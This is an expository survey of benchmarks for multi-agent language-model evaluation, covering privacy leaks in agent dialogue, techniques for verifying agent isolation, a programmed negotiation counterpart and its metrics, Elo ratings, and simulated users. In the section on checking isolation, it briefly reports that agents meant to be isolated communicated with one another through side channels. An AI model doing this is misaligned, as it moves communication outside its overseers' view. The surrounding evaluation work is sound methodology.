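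Later work suggests that hiding information need not make conversations worse. *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a private goal and had GPT-4o infer the partner's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions before every reply. These agents beat a full-information Script mode on key measures of dialogue quality, and the researchers suggest that having to infer a partner's state of mind can make dialogue more thoughtful.

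That may be so, but their agents also drafted several replies per turn and used three GPT-4o evaluators to pick the best one for empathy, strategy and consistency. Any of these steps could account for the improvement. Good dialogue is also different from reaching a goal, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

### Choosing who should hear

In SocialGym, the phase of the game determines who hears a message, but in an office the speaker has to decide and may get it wrong. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this decision, with 160 workplace scenarios for three to five agents. It modifies SOTOPIA's software, which gave all agents the same observation each turn. That works for two agents, but a third would overhear everything. In the new version, an agent can name the recipients of a message, and only they receive it. If it names nobody, the message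 goes to everyone.

In one scenario, a manager, a human resources officer and a finance officer are planning layoffs. The manager needs to find out the earliest date the rules allow. The human resources officer knows the rules, but must keep secret that one employee is on protected leave. Each agent's instructions list the facts it may announce, the facts it may share only in a direct message and the facts it must keep secret. The agents also get a guide to which role knows about which subject, but they have to work out for themselves what to ask.

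A GPT-5.2 judge reads the transcript and produces four scores between 0 and 1:

- *Disclosure* measures whether agents gave the facts they were allowed to share to the right people through the right channel.
- *Inquiry* measures whether they asked the right expert for what they lacked.
- *Efficiency* measures how early they obtained the information they needed.
- *Critical privacy violations* measures how often they exposed restricted information, so lower is better.

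The overall score is a geometric mean, so a very poor result on one measure pulls the total toward zero no matter how good the others are.

GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the six models, 0.53 with plain instructions and 0.62 with a "coach". The coach is an extra call to the same model before each turn to identify what the other agents know and want and where the privacy risks lie. Inquiry was the weakest skill in every case. No combination of model and prompting method scored above 0.32 on it, and GPT-5 scored at most 0.29, although its disclosure score was always at least 0.75. When agents failed to make a necessary inquiry, they had not asked at all in 79.8% of cases, had asked the wrong person in 10.3%, and had used the wrong channel in 9.9%.

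The agents' instructions probably contribute to this gap. They specify what to share, but an agent has to infer what to ask from a general objective. The inquiry score is therefore a reasonable test of whether agents notice what they don't know, but the gap would likely shrink if the instructions listed the missing facts.

With the coach, GPT-4o shared more without leaking more. Its disclosure score rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while its rate of critical privacy violations fell from 9.2% to 1.9%. The overall score can still hide a serious leak. With plain instructions, Llama-4-Maverick had a higher overall score than DeepSeek-R1 (0.38 versus 0.24) but also a much higher violation rate (24.3% versus 1.5%). Anyone choosing a model to handle personnel files would want to see the violation rate separately.

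### Guarding secrets and guessing them

*AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well agents keep their own secrets while learning those of others. Its scenarios are adapted from film and television scripts, and some give characters private information. Agents are told to pursue their goals while hiding their secrets as well as they can. After the conversation, each agent answers multiple-choice questions about what the others were hiding. Its score as an attacker is the share it gets right, and its score as a defender is one minus the share that others get right about its own secrets.

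GPT-4o answered 76.86% of these questions correctly, while random guessing among four options would give 25%. But when the researchers put 100 of the questions to the models before any conversation had taken place, GPT-4o already answered 62% correctly. Much of the supposedly private information was therefore easy to guess from the scenario description.

This affects the defenders' scores too. Had an agent said nothing at all, GPT-4o would presumably still have guessed right about 62% of the time, and the silent agent would have earned a defense score of only 0.38. Mou and colleagues conclude that most models are weak at defense, but part of that weakness may belong to the questions. A better measure of what a conversation gave away would use the same questions twice:

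$$\text{information revealed} = P(\text{correct after the conversation}) - P(\text{correct before it}).$$

For GPT-4o this comes to about 15 points, but the figure is only approximate because the two percentages come from different sets of questions. The models, all old by now, had different strengths. Qwen2.5-14b was good at inferring secrets, Llama-3-8b was better at keeping them, and GPT-4o did well at both.

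Leaks are easier to measure when the secret is a single word, as in SocialGym's Chameleon. Four of the five players, the Citizens, know the word, but the Chameleon does not. All five give a clue, then the group discusses who the Chameleon is and votes. A Chameleon who is caught gets to guess the word, so the Citizens need to show one another that they know it without revealing it.

Weak models give away the word in their clues. Qwen3-1.7B's Citizens gave the word itself as a clue in every game, and in one game all four gave "sleet" as a clue for *sleet*. GPT-5-mini's and GPT-4o's Citizens never did this, but they named the word during the discussion in 70% and 96% of games, respectively. In one game, GPT-5-mini's Citizens gave the careful clues *scrum*, *tackle*, *ruck* and *lineout*, and then one of them explained that these all pointed to rugby. According to He and colleagues, the leaks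 come from having to justify a suspicion, because the easiest way to show that a clue is good or bad is to compare it with the word.

The leaks helped caught Chameleons, who guessed the word in 63% of games when someone had named it in discussion, compared with 15% when nobody had. Both figures exclude games in which a clue had already given the word away. More than a third of the caught Chameleons missed a word that was in their own transcript, so the same leaks could do more harm against stronger opponents.

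He and colleagues caution that the prompt does not warn Citizens that the Chameleon reads their messages. A Citizen could work this out, because the rules list the Chameleon among the players in the discussion and its messages appear in the transcript. Without a warning, though, the leak rate combines two failures, since some models may not realize the Chameleon is listening and others may realize it and talk anyway. Adding a one-sentence warning and replaying the same games would help to separate them.

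Designers choose who can see a message and, separately, what agents believe about who can see it. The Mindreaders prompt that Zhou and colleagues print has the opposite problem from Chameleon's. Each agent reads that only it can see its goal, but its partner can see that goal too. In the chair negotiation, the reply format might include a field for private notes. The software should hide these notes from the seller, and the buyer's instructions should state this. Otherwise the buyer may leave the field empty out of caution or carelessly put its limit in the wrong field.

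### Checking that the agents are really separated

A benchmark's software can fail to enforce its stated visibility rule. According to Zhou and colleagues, each model in Agents mode had access only to its own character's information. But the example prompt they print for this mode includes the partner's secret, that he is descended from a wealthy oil tycoon, and marks only his goal as unknown. If the experiment used the same template, agents could see their partners' secrets, and the comparison between modes would still show the effect of hiding goals but not of hiding secrets.

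The safest way to prevent such errors is never to give an agent the information. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for a nine-player version of Werewolf in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*. Only the game engine stores the true roles. Before each decision, the software builds a new prompt for the agent from public events, that agent's private observations, the list of living players and the legal moves. The agent receives this prompt and has no access to the engine's memory, so isolation doesn't depend on a model obeying an instruction to ignore what it can see.

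Automated tests check that the text each agent receives contains only what that agent should see. The researchers also filtered what the agents wrote, and found no leaked role information that got past the filter in 11,724 decisions. That is reassuring, but there may have been leaks the filter didn't recognize. The filter also checked only the agents' output, so a designer still needs to test their input.

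One way to test for leaks is to plant a secret. In the chair negotiation, the designer could put a meaningless code word, say "brindlemoss", in the seller's private instructions and replace both models with programs that give fixed replies, none of which contain the word. The designer then searches everything the buyer's model would have received, including its instructions, the conversation history, tool results and error messages. If the word appears, the software leaked it, since neither agent could have.

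A code word only catches leaks in which the software copies text. To find subtler leaks, the designer can run the same episode twice with fixed replies and the same random numbers, changing only the seller's limit from 70 dollars to 60. The buyer's prompts should match character for character. If they differ, the limit is affecting what the buyer sees, even if the number never appears, perhaps because the software calculates the list price from it.

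The designer runs these tests before the benchmark starts. Once real models are playing, the designer needs a delivery log that records each message's sender, phase, scope and receiver list, the agents that received it, and the exact prompt each agent got. A separate program can then use the rules to work out who should have received each message and compare that with the log.

The log also shows who gave a secret away. In Spyfall, He and colleagues found 91 games in which a player other than the Spy said the secret location, but in 15 of them the Spy had already said it. Without the order of messages, all 91 would look like failures to keep the secret.

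A message log covers only the channels the designer knows about. Agents that can write files, run code or use the internet may find others. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. If the buyer and seller of the chair have access to the same folder, the designer has to search that folder as well as the message log for the planted code word.

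## Hidden limits and programmed counterparts

Suppose the buyer of the chair pays 88 dollars to a seller whose hidden minimum is 70. If another language model plays the seller, the price alone doesn't show what went wrong. The buyer may have given in too early, or the seller may have been one that would have held out for 88 against anyone. Replaying the negotiation with the same two models doesn't settle the question, because nobody can write down the rule a language model uses to decide when to concede.

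A programmed seller follows a known rule, so the designer can look up its limit, calculate its chance of accepting 75 dollars in any round, and work out how much a better buyer would have gained. Every model also negotiates with the same program, so differences between their scores come from the models, their instructions, or chance. TERMS-Bench uses this approach for negotiations over a single price. The model exchanges offers for up to ten rounds with a program that makes some of its choices at random.

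### How the program bargains

Before each episode, the software draws three hidden facts about the counterpart: its limit, which economists call a reservation price; its urgency, from 0 to 1; and its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The evaluated model receives its own limit and the range of prices it may offer, and has to infer the counterpart's hidden facts. It buys in some episodes and sells in others. In the examples below, the counterpart sells the chair with a limit of 70 dollars and an urgency of 0.5, and offers can range from 0 to 100 dollars.

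If the seller always opened $15 above its limit, a model could learn to find the limit by subtracting $15. Zhang and colleagues therefore randomize the opening demand, so a neutral seller with a limit of $70 may open at about $75 to $90.

When the buyer offers a price $p$, the program compares it with the seller's limit $r$ and refuses anything lower. Otherwise it accepts with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}, \qquad g = 6\,\frac{p - r}{R} + \kappa - 2\left(1 - \sqrt{k/K}\right) + h.$$

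Here $R$ is the width of the price range (100 dollars), $\kappa$ is the seller's urgency, $k$ is the current round and $K$ is the last one. Generous offers and high urgency make acceptance more likely, and the third term makes the seller reluctant in early rounds. The last term, $h$, depends on the seller's stance and on how the buyer has moved so far. Without $h$, the formula gives these chances of acceptance:

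| Buyer's offer | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 dollars | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 70 dollars | 30% | 48% | 62% |
| 80 dollars | 43% | 63% | 75% |
| 90 dollars | 58% | 75% | 85% |

The term $h$ gives the buyer a reason to work out the seller's stance. The program treats a buyer as rigid if its last raise was less than a tenth of the price range. A buyer that opens at 60 dollars and raises its offer by 5 each time counts as rigid, and its fifth offer is 80. In one of the benchmark's settings, a conciliatory seller accepts that offer 71% of the time, a neutral one 62% and an aggressive one 49%.

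A seller that doesn't accept may walk away, but only if the offer is below its limit and the negotiation has reached round 5. If the buyer is still offering 60 dollars, the chance that the seller walks away is 18% in round 5 and 43% in round 9.

If the seller stays, it moves its price part of the way from its last offer to its limit. A neutral seller that last asked for 90 dollars moves 26% of the way and asks for 84.80, plus or minus random noise. The seller lowers its price less for a buyer who concedes quickly. If the buyer has been adding 10 dollars a round, the seller comes down only to 85.80, and in the harshest setting an aggressive seller stays at 90.

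The program fixes its move first, then picks a tone and a posture (conceding, holding firm or applying pressure). GPT-5.2 writes a message to match but cannot change the decision or the price. The evaluated model reads the message but does not see the tone and posture labels. None of the formulas takes the evaluated model's message as an input, so a moving story about a student's budget gets a reply but does not lower the price.

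By changing the settings, Zhang and colleagues produce six kinds of counterpart. Four of them form a grid:

| What mainly drives its prices | Words reflect its stance | Words are always neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Its hidden limit, urgency and stance | Candid | Taciturn |
| The other side's recent offers | Expressive | Strategic |

The fifth kind, Stochastic, has noisy prices and unreliable words. The sixth, Adversarial, bargains hard and always sounds hostile. The evaluated model does not know which kind it faces.

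### Agreement rate and surplus share

Any price between 70 and 90 dollars creates 20 dollars of value, called the surplus. At 85 dollars the buyer gets 5 of the 20, a share of 0.25. For episodes in which a deal is possible, the benchmark reports three figures:

- The *agreement rate* is the fraction of these episodes that end in a deal.
- The *surplus share given agreement* is the evaluated model's average share in the episodes that end in a deal.
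- The *overall surplus share* is its average share in all of them, with a failed negotiation counting as zero.

Suppose $n$ of $N$ negotiations end in a deal, and $s_i$ is the model's share in negotiation $i$. Failed negotiations add nothing to the sum, so

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i}_{\text{overall share}} = \underbrace{\frac{n}{N}}_{\text{agreement rate}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i}_{\text{share given agreement}}.$$

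A model can therefore score badly by failing to reach deals or by conceding too much. A buyer who always closes at a share of 0.50 has an overall share of 0.50, which is 10 dollars per chair. A tougher buyer who closes 70% of the time, but at a share of 0.75, has an overall share of 0.525, or 10.50 dollars. Ranking the two by agreement rate would put the worse negotiator first. The tougher buyer stays ahead as long as it closes more than two thirds of its negotiations.

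### Episodes with no possible deal

In a third of the episodes, the seller's limit is higher than the buyer's. If the chair's seller needs 95 dollars and the buyer can pay at most 90, no price suits both. At 92 dollars, the buyer would lose 2 and the seller 3. Any agreement in these episodes is an error, and the *false agreement rate* is the fraction of them that end in agreement. Without them, a benchmark could not test whether a model refuses a deal when it should.

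If two language models negotiated, either could be responsible for a false agreement. At 88 dollars only the seller would have broken its limit, and at 96 only the buyer. The programmed counterpart never offers or accepts a price beyond its own limit, so a false agreement always means the evaluated model has broken its limit.

Twelve of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested had no false agreements in 600 episodes, and Qwen3.6-Plus had one. But a model can avoid false agreements without recognizing that no deal is possible. Claude Opus 4.7 ended only 7.5% of these negotiations itself, and in the rest the programmed counterpart walked away. GPT-4o-mini ended all of them, but it also failed to close almost half of the negotiations in which a deal was possible. Three simple baseline programs also had no false agreements, although they never walk away and only move a fixed fraction of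 the remaining distance toward their limit with each offer.

Checking every move against the model's limit catches errors that checking only the final deal would miss. Qwen3.6-Plus offered or accepted a price beyond its limit in 37 episodes. In all 37, no price was within both sides' limits, and 36 ended without a deal. A buyer who can pay at most 90 dollars but offers 93 has made a mistake, even if a seller who needs at least 95 turns the offer down. GLM-5.1, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also broke their limits only when no price was within both sides' limits.

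A designer who wants to know whether a model can recognize a hopeless negotiation has to record how it ended, because the payoff is zero whether the model leaves, the program leaves or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues do this and report the model's own exits separately.

### What the study found

Each of the 13 models played the same 1,800 episodes, with the same limits, urgency, stances and opening demands. The table shows five of the models and the best baseline program, which moves 30% of the way to its limit with each offer.

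| Player | Agreement rate | Share given agreement | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Baseline program (30%) | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini, which is older and smaller, closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so agreement rate barely separates current models. Among those that closed at least 97%, overall shares still ranged from 0.522 to 0.694. For the chair, a share of 0.522 corresponds to paying about 80 dollars, and 0.694 to paying about 76. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which agreed most often, had the lowest share in this group.

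The ranking of the top models depends partly on how the benchmark averages results. It averages shares of the surplus, so half of a $2 surplus counts as much as half of a $40 one. Averaging dollars instead would put GLM-5.1 slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, at $17.54 against $17.42 per possible deal. The ranking also depends on the mix of episodes. In the hardest fifth, where the bargaining range tends to be narrow and the counterpart aggressive, Claude Opus 4.6 drops to fifth place and Gemini 3.1 Pro leads. Of the 13 models, 12 kept a larger share of the surplus as sellers than as buyers.

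Other studies also find that agreement is a poor measure of a deal's quality. In *PrefBench*, Lei (2026) notes that models selling to simulated buyers can close many deals and still price poorly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain with one another over supply contracts. The models agreed in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a calculated equilibrium, and lost between 21% and 34% of the surplus to delay.

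Zhang and colleagues' main test has no penalty for delay, which favors models that negotiate for longer. As the seller making the first offer, GLM-5.1 averaged 5.03 rounds and kept at least 0.75 of the surplus, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 2.14 rounds and kept 0.55. If each round after the first reduced the value of a deal by 10%, both models would keep about 0.49, by a rough calculation. A company that pays for every hour of negotiation might therefore do just as well with Doubao.

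### When words lower the surplus

The grid of counterparts makes it possible to measure how models respond to sellers' messages. Candid and Taciturn sellers follow the same pricing rules, and so do Expressive and Strategic ones. The sellers in each pair differ in whether their messages reflect their stance. A model that ignored the messages would do about equally well with both sellers in a pair, while one that used them well should do better with the seller whose messages are informative.

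All 13 models got a lower overall share with Candid and Expressive counterparts than with Taciturn and Strategic ones, by between 0.009 for GPT-5.4 and 0.072 for GPT-5.5. For nine of the models, the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. The largest loss is 1.44 dollars on a 20-dollar surplus. The counterpart's messages can't change the program's prices, so the loss must come from how the models react to the messages. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages lead models to concede too much and that pressure disrupts their bargaining.

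They also reran part of the test without any messages from the counterpart, using three models and about 240 episodes each. The overall share rose from 0.670 to 0.706 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.588 to 0.630 for Grok 4.20 and from 0.188 to 0.216 for GPT-4o-mini. Only Grok's increase is clearly distinguishable from chance, but all three changes are in the same direction as the main result.

### Splitting the gap to the best policy

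A low share may mean that a model misjudged the seller, that the seller's offers revealed too little, or that the model knew enough but bargained badly. Since the program's rules are known, Zhang and colleagues can calculate a reference policy that is close to the best possible play against it. They start from the last round, find the best move in each situation, and work backward to the first.

They then test the evaluated model with three levels of information:

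1. On its own, the model has to infer the seller's limit, urgency and stance from prices and messages.
2. With correct beliefs, it also receives the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign after seeing the same history. For the seller's limit, for example, it gets a best estimate and a 90% interval.
3. With the hidden facts, it learns the seller's actual limit, urgency and stance.

If $U$ is the average payoff in each case and $U^*$ is that of the reference policy, the gap splits into three parts:

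$$U^* - U_{\text{own}} = \underbrace{(U_{\text{beliefs}} - U_{\text{own}})}_{\text{inference}} + \underbrace{(U_{\text{facts}} - U_{\text{beliefs}})}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{(U^* - U_{\text{facts}})}_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose the reference policy earns 16 dollars per chair, while the evaluated model earns 10 on its own, 11 with correct beliefs and 15 with the hidden facts. Of the 6-dollar gap, 1 dollar is due to inference, 4 to uncertainty and 1 to control. Correcting its beliefs about the seller would help this model only a little, because most of its loss comes from not knowing the seller's exact limit.

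For four of the models, the gap splits as follows:

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The components measure how earnings change when the model gets more information, so they can be negative. GPT-4o-mini's −6% for inference means it earned less when given correct beliefs than when using its own. The extra numbers may have interfered with its reasoning, or it may have been unable to turn them into a price. A small inference component, like the 1% for Claude Opus 4.7, could mean that the model's own beliefs about the seller were already accurate, or that correct beliefs were of little use to it.

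A negative control component means that the model, once it knew the hidden facts, earned more than the reference policy. This is possible because the reference policy acts on probabilities without knowing those facts. It may offer 74 dollars to a seller who would take 70, while a model that knows the limit can offer exactly 70. The reference policy also works with a simplified grid of prices and beliefs, which lowers its earnings a little further. A control component near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model bargains well. To isolate bargaining skill, a designer could compare the model with a reference policy that also knows the hidden facts.

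A separate experiment shows more directly whether models can use what they know. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5, which was not among the 13, and GPT-4o-mini progressively more information about the counterpart. With no messages from the counterpart, their overall shares were:

| What the model knows about the counterpart | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its offers | 0.558 | 0.201 |
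| The program's formulas | 0.610 | 0.165 |
| Also its kind, urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| Also its limit | 0.967 | 0.182 |

Once GPT-5 knew the limit, it took almost the whole surplus. GPT-4o-mini could report the limit almost perfectly but did no better than before. It failed to use the information, much like the model in the rock-paper-scissors experiment that predicted its opponent's move and still lost.

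The instructions also account for some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues used an automated method to rewrite the strategy advice given to GPT-5 after practice episodes. On 1,800 test episodes, the model's surplus score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38% of the distance to a policy with full information. Its deal rate fell by about 7 percentage points, so the gain came from turning down poor deals.

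### Would the results hold against people?

Skill against a program may not carry over to people or to other models. Suppose a buyer knows that the seller's limit is 70 dollars and offers 70 in every round. Under the acceptance formula, a neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5 will accept before time runs out more than 99% of the time, even though the buyer takes the whole surplus. Many people would refuse such a deal out of pride or anger. People also respond to arguments, which have no effect on the program, so a model gets no credit here for explaining well why a scratched chair should cost less.

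Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the program behaves like a person. They based its rules on bargaining research but did not fit them to human negotiations, and they call the reference policy optimal only within their simulator. They tested six kinds of counterpart, which helps somewhat, and the models' bargaining styles stayed much the same across all six. But all six use the same formulas with different settings, so a weakness in the formulas would affect them all.

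Their main evidence that the results generalize comes from real product prices. They rebuilt the episodes from the price histories of 831 Amazon products and gave 11 of the models a description of each item and its usual price. This made the task quite different. The median bargaining range covered about a quarter of the permitted prices in the original episodes but 1.3% in the new ones, where a model that tried prices at random would rarely find it.

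The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two versions. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first and GPT-4o-mini last, although GLM-5.1 fell from second to fifth and Qwen3.6-Plus dropped from 0.604 to 0.492. Informative words had a weaker effect, lowering the shares of 8 of the 11 models, usually by less than before.

This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one artificial set of prices. It does not test the objection about people and other models, because the counterpart followed the same rules in both versions. A model that had found a way to exploit those rules could do well in both.

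To test the objection, researchers would need to have the same models bargain with people and then compare the two rankings. *PieArena* (2026) shows that collecting human evidence is feasible, though on a much smaller scale. It gathered 167 human negotiation sessions at a business school and more than 25,000 transcripts of language models negotiating.

Without such a comparison, some failures found with a programmed counterpart are safer to generalize than others. A buyer that pays more than its limit loses money no matter who is selling. But whether it should raise its offer by 5 dollars or by 10 depends on how the seller reacts, and a program may not react as a person would.

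## Language models as opponents and simulated users

A language model can replace a program as the seller of the chair. It will respond to an argument about a scratched leg, and it may refuse an insulting offer. But the meaning of the buyer's score then depends on which model played the seller.

### Self-play, one opponent or a pool

In self-play, the same model plays both the buyer and the seller. When the two copies agree on a price, their shares of the surplus add up to 1. Averaged over both roles, the model's overall share is therefore

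$$\text{overall share} = \frac{\text{agreement rate}}{2}.$$

Self-play can't rank bargainers, because two stubborn copies of a model that always reach a deal score 0.5, the same as two generous copies. It can show whether copies of a model reach deals and whether the rules favor one side.

Giving every evaluated model the same opponent makes their scores comparable. Among the earlier game benchmarks that He and colleagues survey, MAgIC used GPT-4 as the opponent and LLMArena used GPT-3.5. But a model may score well by exploiting a habit that other opponents don't have. The opponent can also become unavailable. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which an earlier benchmark had used, but it was no longer available after October 2025.

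A pool of opponents makes it harder to score well by exploiting one habit. In the notation of the first section, the model's score against $M$ opponents is the average

$$J_{\text{pool}}(\pi_A) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} J(\pi_A;\, \pi_j, \mathcal{P}, \mu).$$

This average depends on which opponents are in the pool. A buyer that gains 15 dollars from a soft seller and 5 from a tough one averages 12.50 against three soft sellers and one tough one, but 7.50 against one soft seller and three tough ones. In a round-robin, every model plays every other, so all face nearly the same opponents.

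### What an Elo rating predicts

A round-robin produces wins and losses for every pair of models, and an Elo rating condenses them into one number per model. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

In SocialGym's hidden-role games, GPT-5-mini has a rating of 1139 and Qwen3-1.7B has 857. The gap is 282 points, so GPT-5-mini should win about 84% of the time. On this scale, equal ratings give each player a 50% chance of winning, and a gap of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of ten to one.

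Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them. He and colleagues set the average of their ten models to 1000, so if three strong models joined the pool, the other models' ratings would fall even if they played exactly as before.

Chess federations adjust ratings after each game or event. He et al. instead fit all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter. They use a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best explain the recorded wins and losses. The fit also pulls ratings toward 1000 when there are few results.

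A single rating per model can't represent a cycle. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three end up with the same rating. The rating formula then gives each model a 50% chance of winning every match, although every result is certain. A benchmark should therefore publish the results for each pair alongside the ratings.

The formula can also be reversed to convert a win rate of $p$ into a gap of $400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$ points. He and colleagues used this to measure whether written advice improves play. GPT-5-mini played ten games of Werewolf against itself, read the transcripts and wrote a strategy guide. Werewolves with the guide won 67% of 60 games against villagers run by the same model without it, compared with 37% when neither side had a guide, a gain of about 215 points.

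GPT-5-mini gained an average of 51 points across three games and both sides. Qwen3-32B gained 22, which could be due to chance. A copy of the same model is a good opponent for this experiment because only the guide changes. But the guide may work only against players that play like GPT-5-mini, and the researchers didn't test it against other opponents.

### How SocialGym schedules its games

SocialGym's tournament puts every model in every role and balances how often each pair of models meets. In two-player games, each pair meets six times. In hidden-role games, one model controls a whole team, and each pair again plays six games, three with each assignment of sides. When players compete individually, as in the bluffing game Coup, each seat goes to a different model, and every pair appears together about equally often. The software shuffles the seat order in each episode.

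Without this balance, a model could look more skilled than it is because it happened to play mostly the easier side of a game or to meet mostly weak opponents. The schedule excludes self-play, which would only add a win and a loss to the same model's record.

One model controls every player on a team, so GPT-5-mini's villagers always work with other copies of GPT-5-mini. Its rating doesn't measure how well it would cooperate with another model, let alone with people.

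The ratings may also look more precise than they are. He and colleagues compare each player on one team with each player on the other, so a game of Resistance with three loyal players and two Spies produces six identical results. They calculate margins of error by resampling these pairwise results, which appears to treat the six as independent evidence. Resampling whole games would give wider margins.

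An overall rating also depends on the mix of games. Hidden-role games make up 43% of the competitive episodes, and a ranking based on them alone has a correlation of 0.96 with the overall ranking. The correlation is 0.04 for a ranking based only on the two competitive economic games. The economic ranking is less reliable because it uses only two games, but the overall rating is still a poor guide to how well a model bargains.

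Elo ratings also suit only games with a winner. He and colleagues leave four cooperation and coordination games out of the ratings and instead report how often each model outscored the others in them. That figure can mislead too, because when two players cooperate well, both have succeeded even if one scores higher.

### Separating a model from its persona

Designers often vary the opponent by giving one model several personas, such as a stubborn seller and an easygoing one. This is cheaper than adding models, but it may produce less variety than it seems to. To find out, a designer can have every model play every persona. Suppose a buyer pays these average prices for the chair:

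| | Easygoing seller | Stubborn seller |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76 dollars | 78 dollars |
| Model B | 82 dollars | 84 dollars |

Changing the persona moves the price by 2 dollars, and changing the model moves it by 6 dollars. If model A had played only the easygoing seller and model B only the stubborn one, the designer would have seen a difference of 8 dollars and might have attributed all of it to the persona.

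Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, used this design in a simulated social network. They took personas from Moltbook, a real social platform for AI agents, and rotated five open-weight models among them over 214 simulations. They then measured how much of the variation in comments per post each factor explained:

| Models in the network | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
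|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Posts by agents running on gpt-oss-20b drew the most comments in 94% of the simulations that included it. The same persona received 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss-20b played it and 8.9 when Magistral-Small did. From word patterns in the posts alone, the researchers could identify the model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time.

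Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model's influence grows as more models join the network. However, every four-model simulation included both the most popular and the least popular model, while only one in ten possible pairs includes both. Some of the rise may therefore come from which models were present rather than how many.

Commenting on a social network also differs from negotiating a price, and the personas consisted of a name, a short biography and some old posts. An instruction never to go below 80 dollars would probably affect behavior more than such a persona. Still, a benchmark in which one model plays ten sellers shouldn't claim to have ten independent opponents.

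### What a simulated user knows and withholds

In many benchmarks, an assistant helps a customer, and only the assistant is scored. Hiring people to play the customer thousands of times is expensive, so a language model usually does it. This set-up comes from tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Yao and colleagues released in June 2024, and several later benchmarks extend it. In this literature, "agent" usually means the assistant being tested.

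Tau-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task that Seshadri and colleagues reproduce, the simulated user has received an order and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a colored backlight, the user would rather exchange only the thermostat. The assistant sees none of this and has to learn it in conversation, look up the products and follow the shop's rules.

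An episode succeeds if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the assistant has told the user everything the task requires. The software checks both, so nobody has to judge the conversation.

The simulated user's instructions determine what the assistant has to find out. A user who recites the whole order, including the fallback for the keyboard, leaves the assistant with nothing to ask. Later benchmarks in the tau-bench family therefore give every simulated user this rule: "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it." The user also must not invent facts or stop before reaching its goal. In some tasks, the user also has tools, such as a phone's settings, and must report truthfully what they show.

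In *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the simulated customer has to approve transactions as well as answer questions. The 50 tasks come from the workflows of a payments company. Each approval covers one request on its current terms, so the assistant must ask again if the fee changes. The customer carries out one requested action at a time, reports the result and hands the turn back to the assistant.

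A simulated user can break any of these rules, and the assistant's score gives no direct sign that it has.

### The same assistant with seven different users

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how much the choice of user model matters. It kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant and had seven models play the user in 375 tasks about telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. It also scored each user's fidelity, or how well it followed its instructions.

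| Model playing the user | Assistant's mean reward | User's fidelity | User's cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | $0.056 |
| Sonnet-4-6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | $0.025 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | $0.018 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | $0.014 |

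The same assistant's reward varies by 15.2 percentage points depending on which model simulates the user. Excluding one simulated user, GPT-5.4-mini, roughly halves the range to 7.6 points. A high reward doesn't mean the simulated user was faithful, since the assistant got nearly its best result with Qwen3.6-35B, which broke its instructions in more than a third of conversations.

To measure fidelity, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote between four and eight criteria for each task, GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed them, and Claude then graded the conversations. A conversation passes only if the user meets every criterion that applies:

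$$f_i = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\text{criterion } j \text{ passes}\}.$$

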